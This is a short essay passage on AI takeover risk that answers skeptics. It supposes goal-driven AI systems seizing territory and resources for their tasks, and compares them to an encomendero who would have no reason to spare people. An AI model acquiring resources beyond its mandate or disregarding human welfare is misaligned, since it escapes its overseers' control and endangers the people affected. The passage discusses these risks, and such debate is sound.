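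The skeptics are right that an AI won't necessarily have a conqueror's ambitions, and that enormous harm can happen without a plan. But people already give AI systems goals and let them work through many steps without further instructions. A system could seek territory simply because its task requires electricity and buildings. Whether training will produce systems with lasting, unintended goals is an open question.

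If the skeptics are right that an AI would want nothing, the argument that it would spare people because it needs them also fails. An encomendero had a reason to keep his workers alive, since he wanted their tribute, but an AI without wants would have no reason to protect the people who kept it running.
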